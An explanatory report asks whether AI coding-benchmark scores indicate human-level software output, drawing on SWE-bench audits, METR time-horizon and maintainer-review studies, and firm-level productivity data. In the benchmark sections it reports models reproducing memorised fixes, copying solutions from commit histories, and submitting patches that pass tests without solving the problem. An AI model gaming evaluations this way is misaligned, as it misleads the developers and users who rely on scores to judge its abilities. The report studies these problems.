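# Does success on well-specified coding tasks show that AI is nearing human-level output in software work?

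## What the question asks and how software gets made

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs programs and tests, and revises its own work. The companies that build these agents compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. On most coding benchmarks, an automated grader runs tests that the agent cannot see and marks its answer as a pass or a fail. AI companies use the results to promote new models, and their customers use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra noted in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

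The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, where an agent has to add features to real software projects, has reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Yet firms that adopt coding agents do not seem to finish much more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found no statistically significant rise in completed work after adoption. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

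Both figures can be true, because a pass rate is the share of tasks solved, while Chen and Stratton measured a change in how much a firm finishes. Their data end in March 2026, before Claude Fable 5 came out, so delay may explain some of the gap. It is not obvious that a high pass rate forecasts output, though people often read it that way. Do high scores on clearly described, automatically checked tasks show that AI can produce software about as fast as human developers do?

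### How a change becomes software

Suppose a firm sells booking software to dental clinics. Some clinics have several locations and receive one combined invoice, which their bookkeepers then split by hand. A few of them complain. Before anyone can program a fix, someone at the firm has to notice the complaints, decide that they matter more than the forty other items on its list, and work out what would help. The result is a request to let clinics choose one invoice per location. On GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, the request becomes an issue, a page with a discussion thread where people can debate the requirements before work starts.

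Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe what usually happens next. A developer takes the issue and works on a parallel copy of the code, leaving the main version unchanged. The developer records progress in commits, which are saved, described sets of changes to the code that the developer can undo later. The invoice feature might need three commits, one to add a location to each billing record, one to change the invoice layout and one to add tests. When the work looks finished, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed code change that goes to review before it joins the main version.

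A maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, then reads the pull request. Inside a firm, this is often a senior colleague. The maintainer may ask what happens to a refund that covers two locations, or point out that another team already wrote a function for splitting totals. After a round or two of revisions, the maintainer merges the pull request into the main version.

Clinics don't see the feature until the firm publishes a release, a version of the program that usually comes with a version number and a list of changes. Clinics then have to find the new option and switch it on, and some never will. The feature also stays in the program for years. When tax rules change, or a clinic closes a location halfway through a month, someone has to go back into the code and understand it.

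Every stage leaves a record that researchers can count, and studies differ in what they count. The invoice feature is perhaps two hundred lines of code, three commits, one pull request, one resolved issue and a small part of one release. If an agent split the same work into nine commits, the commit count would triple and the clinics would get nothing extra. Demirer and colleagues measure developers' output at stages from lines of code through to releases, and find the gains from AI shrink along the way. Chen and Stratton count resolved issues and completed "epics", which are whole projects or features. At the firms they study, a resolved issue means the code has gone live. These measures are much closer to what a customer would recognise as output.

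Coding benchmarks mostly cover the middle of this process. In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, on BLOG@CACM, the Google engineer Satish Chandra complained that reviewing and debugging code, among other stages, had no commonly adopted benchmark. Noticing that bookkeepers are unhappy is even harder to grade automatically.

### Well-specified tasks

A task is well specified if its description and the supplied files are enough to tell a right result from a wrong one. One example is "The program crashes when a clinic has no phone number; fix this crash; these tests must pass." A contractor who had never heard of the firm could do it and would know when it was finished.

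Unlike a well-specified task, the request "Customers find the invoices confusing" leaves open which customers are confused and why. The cause may be the layout, the wording of a discount, or the pricing itself. If it is the pricing, no change to the code will help. Two good developers could respond with quite different work, and the request would give no way to decide which of them was right.

How well a task is specified has little to do with how easy it is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in March 2026, describes AI systems completing software projects that would take people months or more, provided that checking the work is easy and cheap. One example is a compiler for the programming language C, which Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. A compiler is hard to write, but C has a published standard, and an agent can run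 test programs and keep fixing whatever fails. The confusing invoices are a less well-specified task, though they might take a person only one afternoon. On somewhat less well-specified software tasks, the AI's judgement was often the main bottleneck, according to the same paper.

A task can be poorly specified even if a program can grade it. Tests sometimes enforce requirements that are missing from the task description, so an agent can fail after meeting every requirement in the description. OpenAI found such tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

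Someone has to turn a vague request into a well-specified one. For example, they might call three clinics, read the support messages, learn that the problem is refunds, and write "one invoice per location, with refunds on separate lines". A benchmark task normally begins around this point, after much of the thinking is done, so a score provides little evidence about how long the earlier work takes or who could do it.

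### Throughput

Throughput is the amount of accepted, useful work finished per unit of time, including the time people spend requesting, checking and repairing it. Code that a maintainer rejects or that nobody needed does not count.

A small calculation shows why the human time belongs in the definition. Suppose a developer would need $w$ hours to build the invoice feature alone. With an agent, the developer spends $r$ hours writing the request and $c$ hours checking the result. With probability $p$ the result is acceptable, and otherwise the developer throws it away and does the job by hand. The expected human time is then

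$$r + c + (1-p)\,w$$

and the speed-up, meaning the time without AI divided by the time with it, is $w$ divided by that sum. Put in some invented numbers: six hours by hand, half an hour to write the request, an hour and a half to check, and an 80% chance of success. The developer spends 3.2 hours on average, a speed-up of about 1.9. An agent that never failed would bring this to 3 and no further, because the requesting and checking remain. And if the success rate fell below one in three, the developer would do better without the agent.

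A benchmark score is at best an estimate of $p$. The other quantities have to come from watching people work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that turning its own results into a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves, which calls for much richer data, such as screen recordings (METR, 2026). It also warned that the quantities change together. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each remaining intervention takes longer.

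The formula is too harsh in one respect, since developers usually repair a flawed attempt instead of discarding it. It also ignores waiting time, which matters little if the developer has other things to do. Someone who runs five agents at once may get five features written in a morning, but then has five pull requests to check, so $c$ matters most.

### Three readings of "human-level"

People who say that AI has reached, or is nearing, human level in software can mean quite different things.

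They may mean that an AI working alone matches a developer on the same task, which this report calls the same-task reading. Benchmarks are direct evidence on this reading, especially when they also record how people perform. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, generally giving them the same instructions as the agents. The result is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so raw speed is not really in dispute. It is less clear which human they match. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project could well be quicker.

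The assisted-developer reading is that a developer with AI outproduces a developer without it. Benchmarks provide little evidence about this. Better evidence comes from experiments that give AI tools to some developers and not others, and from records of what developers produced before and after adopting the tools. Records from a single project can also be suggestive. The research group Epoch AI took the merged changes in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of contributor-days, one person's output came to more than 24 hours of such work. That is hard to explain without a large boost from AI, though the hours are model estimates, and people who work on a coding agent may not be typical users.

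The whole-job reading is the most ambitious. It requires an AI system to take over everything a developer or a team does, including deciding what to build. Complete paid projects are some evidence for it, as are output and employment at firms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for that model on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of whole freelance projects, but in those projects a client has already decided what to ask for. METR faced a related difficulty when it considered whether an AI with a time horizon of three years could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the person's job with no one's help. METR concluded that there is no right answer, because its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human.

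One of these claims can be true when another is false. Early AI tools that only suggested the next few lines of code could not finish a task alone, but developers could still benefit from them. An agent might match a freelancer on every benchmark task and still add little to a firm's output, if checking its work took nearly as long as doing the work by hand. Of the three, only doing the whole job would let a firm do without a developer entirely.

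### The chain from a test score to more software

To get from a high score to human-level output, one has to accept several claims in turn.

1. The test is sound. Correct work passes and incorrect work fails. *Position* (2026), a paper on the mismatch between coding benchmarks and engineering practice, raises two doubts: a score reflects the software around a model as well as the model, and grading against a single reference solution penalises valid alternatives. Flaws of this kind do not all flatter the AI. Overly strict tests push scores down and thin tests push them up.

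2. Passing work is acceptable. The invoice code may pass every test and still be unreadable, or lack the documentation that the next developer will need. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests to see how far apart the two standards are. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives a reason to expect a gap: nobody can easily write a test for whether documentation is good.

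3. The tasks are typical. A benchmark of crash fixes tells a firm little if its developers spend most of the week on something else. The original SWE-bench drew on just 12 projects, all in the language Python, as Chandra pointed out. Selection can also work against the AI, since, as METR says of its own practice, benchmark developers mostly write tasks that current models cannot yet do.

4. The missing knowledge can be supplied. Perhaps one accountant at the firm knows why refunds follow an odd rule, and the rule is written down nowhere. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*, reported on an attempt to test this. Researchers put agents into a simulated company where colleagues held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements, and the agents passed most of the tests but fully completed few of the assignments.

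5. Saved time becomes value. If AI makes a feature ten times cheaper, developers will build features that were not worth building before. Those are worth less, on average, than the ones they would have built anyway, so a large speed-up can go with a modest gain.

6. More code becomes more software. Someone has to review, merge and release the extra code, and customers have to want it. If those stages run at their old pace, the code waits.

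The inference can go wrong even if no link breaks completely. If a fifth of the gain disappeared at each of the six links, about a quarter would be left. The actual losses are not equal, and some overlap, but they do compound. How many links matter depends on the claim. Claiming that an agent matches a new hire on a given crash fix requires little more than a sound test and a decent standard of acceptance. Claiming that AI will double what a firm ships requires nearly all the links to hold. Taking over the whole job adds a requirement that is not on the list, because the system would have to decide whether to work on the crash fix or the confusing invoices.

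All of these links can also get stronger. Agents may learn to write the documentation, ask the accountant about refunds, or review each other's pull requests, so evidence that a link was weak in 2025 does not show that it is still weak. Researchers can skip the chain by counting finished software directly, as Chen and Stratton do, but this takes longer. A benchmark score is available the day a model comes out, whereas a study of firms has to wait until they have bought the tools, changed how they work and shipped something.

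## Why high scores could mean human-level output

Four largely independent arguments support reading high scores as a sign of human-level output.

### Skill carries over from one task to another

Developers who are good at fixing crashes are usually good at adding features too, and AI systems show a similar pattern. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would make little sense unless models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. Astra led in one subject and came close in the other, which fits the idea of a general skill. The skill is still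 uneven, since the six-point gap between Astra's subject scores is larger than its four-point overall lead over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

If AI skill is general, a benchmark can indicate how well a system would do a developer's everyday work without resembling that work, as long as both draw on the same ability. It would then matter less that the original SWE-bench used only 12 projects. Outside software, METR found similar exponential growth in the length of tasks agents could complete, though that length varied widely between fields.

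However, a correlation between benchmarks only helps to show which of two models is better, not whether either is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The argument must also assume that skill carries over to work that no program can grade. One reason to doubt this is that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. That is harder to do when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as MIT Technology Review pointed out in an article summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable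 Tasks* (2026). METR had asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing a good test is very different from fixing invoices, but both require someone to decide what is worth doing.

### Large projects split into pieces that a program can check

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, an agent that is reliable only on tasks of up to an hour could finish a project of any size if someone could cut it into one-hour pieces.

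The pieces need checks. Suppose a project has 100 pieces and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. With no checks, the chance that the whole project is right is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If every piece has a sound test and the agent can redo whatever fails, it needs about 105 attempts on average, and the project works. (This assumes that a second attempt has as good a chance as the first.)

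A large rewrite in 2026 suggests how much software AI can produce. Bun is a set of tools for running, packaging and testing programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, or nearly 50,000 lines a day.

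The new version passed Bun's existing tests on every platform and ran at least as fast as the old one, according to Sumner's pull request, as quoted by bubbles.town. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his report is not neutral. He also used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public, so an ordinary customer might not have got the same result. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was convinced of the switch after he found a Bun version number newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code.

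A rewrite is unusually well specified because the old program shows what the new one must do. Developers can run both on the same input and compare the results as often as they like. Even undocumented knowledge is in the old code in some form. If the dental software firm rewrote its billing system, an agent could reproduce the odd refund rule that only the accountant understands without knowing the reason for it. The people who built the old program also did much of the splitting years earlier, when they divided it into files and functions. Bun, for example, kept its architecture and data structures through the port.

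For a new product, someone would have to write an equally complete description and work out how to divide the work, which is often the hard part. Agents may learn to do that too. The Bun port is strong evidence that agents can complete a huge amount of well-specified work, but weaker evidence about work that starts from a vague request. It also provides little evidence about value to users, who got much the same program as before. Bun's developers expect to benefit mainly because Rust's tools catch memory bugs, which had taken up a great deal of their time.

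### Agents are fast, cheap and easy to multiply

An agent that fails more often than a person can still get more done if its attempts are quick and cheap enough. METR attributes agents' speed partly to their needing fewer steps, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. Newer models can be both faster and more successful. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

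The price of a given level of performance is also falling quickly, but people who use agents for difficult work keep moving to better models and running more of them. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI researchers went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. That is more than most developers earn in a week. This spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents very useful, but using them this heavily is expensive.

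Low prices also make it practical to try the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds half the time would then have a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

But real attempts are not independent. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed third, so even a very large number would probably leave GPT-5's success rate near two thirds, far short of 97%.

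Somebody also has to find the successful attempt. An automated grader can do this with almost no human effort. Without one, a person has to check the attempts, and each one adds to the time required. In the invoice example, checking one result took an hour and a half, so checking five would take seven and a half hours. The developer could have written the feature by hand in six.

Running agents on different tasks avoids that waste. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), developers now do this often enough to complicate METR's measurements of how long each task takes. But every finished task still needs some checking, so the argument from speed and price holds only if checking is cheap or gets cheaper about as fast as the agents do.

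### The tasks that agents finish keep getting longer

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress in coding agents. METR times skilled people on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. Where it lacks good human timings, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI system on each task, usually six times, and checks the runs for cheating.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the human time for a task to the AI's chance of success. One way to write it is

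$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $H$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $H$, the chance is exactly one half. Suppose that $H$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The system would then succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, would be only three hours. None of these numbers is the time that the agent itself spends working. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in two hours, or fail in ten minutes.

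The horizon rose quickly during 2026. At the start of the year, the longest that METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. METR later reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

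The intervals are wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) introduced the collection, only five of the 31 tasks that took at least eight hours had measured human times. In a later note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often created uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. By June, METR (2026) had tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, had focused on the wrong measures of success.

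METR responded with a new collection of much longer and more open-ended tasks, which it used in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, well above Cotra's guess for the end of the year, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. If the horizon kept doubling at that pace, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours some 20 months later.

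The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's method may underrate the agents.

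But a doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time, so the recent growth is more impressive than the early growth.

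The same data can support a more optimistic view, because people fail at long tasks too and a fixed 50% success rate may be an unfair standard for AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. For questions about "human-level" performance, this is probably the best version of the argument, because it compares AI with people directly. But the result depends heavily on how often the testers failed, and a contractor who gives up on an unfamiliar task after a day is a poor proxy for an employee who has to get it working eventually.

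Every version of the argument assumes that the trend will continue and that it applies to ordinary work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) challenges the second assumption with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the implied horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the gap would be large even if the ratios were five times too high, and Naam found that it was growing.

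### What Patel and Erdil expect

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI systems to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. By the autumn of 2026, an AI system had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel acknowledged the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, but replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. On this view,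 a system with poor judgement can still achieve a great deal if it is persistent enough and someone else supplies the problems.

Patel thinks AI research suits such a system even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mostly want more efficient training and smarter models, and they can try thousands of ideas and keep whatever works. Patel also cited METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding properly.

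This reasoning applies less well to most software. The dental software firm has no single number to improve. It could measure how many clinics renew their contracts, but it would wait months for each result and could not test thousands of versions on the clinics. An AI system could plausibly become an excellent AI researcher while the firm's developers still spent their mornings on the phone to bookkeepers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called the idea that current models can do all office work "totally wrong" and argued that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn.

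In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil also expects AI systems to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027. Someone can therefore expect scores to keep rising fast and still think that AI is well over a decade away from doing everyone's job.

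## What a coding score measures and what maintainers accept

Most of the coding benchmarks that AI companies report are modeled on SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its tasks are bugs and missing features that people reported in open-source projects and developers later fixed. Two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, work much the same way, so one task is enough to show what a pass means on any of them.

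### One task from start to finish

Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, checks each new username against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. Someone opened an issue because the check also accepted usernames ending in a line break. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either at the end of the text or just before a final line break. They proposed replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

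A developer made that change in two lines, one for each of Django's two username checks, and it went into the main version. In the benchmark, an agent gets the text of the issue and Django's code from before the fix, but not the developer's solution or the tests. It has to find the two patterns in the code, edit them and submit a patch, which is a list of the lines to change.

The automated grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on correctly fixed code. For this bug, such a test would give Django a username that ends in a line break and pass only if Django rejects it. Tests in the second set pass before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

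An agent could also leave the patterns alone and add ten lines of code that look for line breaks before the check runs. The tests would probably pass and the score would be the same, but a maintainer would probably ask for the two-line version.

### The tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original tasks were unfair. For example, a description might allow several reasonable solutions while the tests accepted only one. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers looking at each, and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies then reported scores on it for most of their new models.

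The 500 tasks are mostly small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer who knew the code to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three to take more than four hours. The human-written fixes changed an average of five lines in the quickest group and 14 in the next. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django.

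Those time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers do four of the tasks from the quickest group, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may not have known the code.

Most of the tasks are small fixes because of how they were chosen. SWE-bench includes only merged changes that came with new or altered tests, which favours isolated bugs. The reviewers then removed issues with unclear wording, which excluded the vague requests that developers also handle. Nearly all the remaining tasks are well specified. Brand and Denain thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself.

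### Strict tests and remembered answers

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

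The most common fault was a test that required a specific detail the task description never mentioned. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never gives that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. Other tests check for work that the description leaves out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but the original developer fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three.

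Such faults lower scores, but OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers, which raises scores. The projects are public, so their code, issues and fixes end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce details of at least some of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change when given only the ID number of the Django username task.

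Remembering the answer can help a model pass faulty tests. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark that February and asked other companies to do the same. Others kept running it, and on September 1 Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, with six more models at 95% or above. Those scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found that about 82 of the 500 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Memorization is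 probably a large part of the explanation. Models may also have become better at guessing what a project's developers would do, but a function name that nobody mentioned is hard to guess. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, instead. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Raykar's *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* gives a median of 55 lines of code per solution, compared with four in SWE-bench Verified.

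But people also rewrote the task descriptions to supply missing information and added requirements based on the tests. Raykar reproduces a task about confirming users' email addresses that comes with a dozen requirements, including which command to use for each of three databases and the need to store the expiry time in milliseconds. A developer would normally have to work out most of this alone or with colleagues, and Raykar considers that the most valuable part of the job. So the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are bigger than those in its predecessor, but at least as well specified.

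The record score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and stopped recommending it. As before, some tests were too strict and some descriptions left out requirements. The engineers who reviewed the tasks also reported that some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks.

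If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks, because the model failed fewer than 20% of all tasks. Broken tasks could then account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points must come from improvement on sound tasks.

Models can also copy answers instead of remembering them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis publishes its own Coding Agent Index, and its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 first on that index with 70 points and GPT-6 Astra at 67.

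Newer models still reproduce memorized answers. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Endor Labs, a security company, removed 63 of the model's solutions from its results because they reproduced the original fixes from training.

### METR's maintainer study

Better tests would still check only what the code does. In a March 2026 METR study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests to see whether patches that pass tests would also pass review.

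Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 and four Claude models had written the pull requests, 265 of which had passed the automated grader. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code. They either accepted each one or asked for changes and gave their main reason.

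The set-up differed from ordinary review in two ways. Projects usually run automatic checks on every pull request, but METR could not do this with such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the AI.

Maintainers' decisions vary, so they would reject some patches no matter who wrote them. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning half the rate for the human patches. METR counted a patch that failed the automated grader as rejected.

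On average, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score after the adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and 34.9 points below without it. The five models had passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so the adjusted gap is slightly less than half of the passing work. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

Objections to finishing touches don't seem to fully explain why the AI scores fell. When METR counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way to a mergeable change as a success, the AI scores still fell by about half. The maintainers did seem to be fussy about finishing touches on the human patches, which they rated as 90% of the way there on average, even though they rejected about a third of them.

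Maintainers rejected some patches because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches fixed the reported problem but broke code elsewhere, and some passed the tests without solving the problem at all. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models.

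METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that the automated grader rejected. OpenAI's audit casts some doubt on this, because it found so many overly strict tests. But when METR checked 31 rejected patches, covering 27 tasks, it found a good patch for only one task. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI looked only at tasks that its model often failed, where unfair tests would be most common. Correcting for the error rate METR found made little difference to the gap.

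The evidence on the trend is much weaker. Automated scores rose faster than acceptance by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than automated scores. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, refitted METR's results and found that a flat line predicted the acceptance rates better than a rising one. It concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models, tested mostly on small fixes, are far too few to support that.

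METR notes that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. It also notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The study therefore provides good evidence about first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025, but much less about what a developer could get from a current agent after a round of comments.

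### Would maintainers merge the work of newer models?

No one seems to have repeated METR's study with models from 2026. The closest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding as one reason for building it. Cognition's maintainers wrote down their standards in advance instead of judging each patch as it came in, as METR's did. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task.

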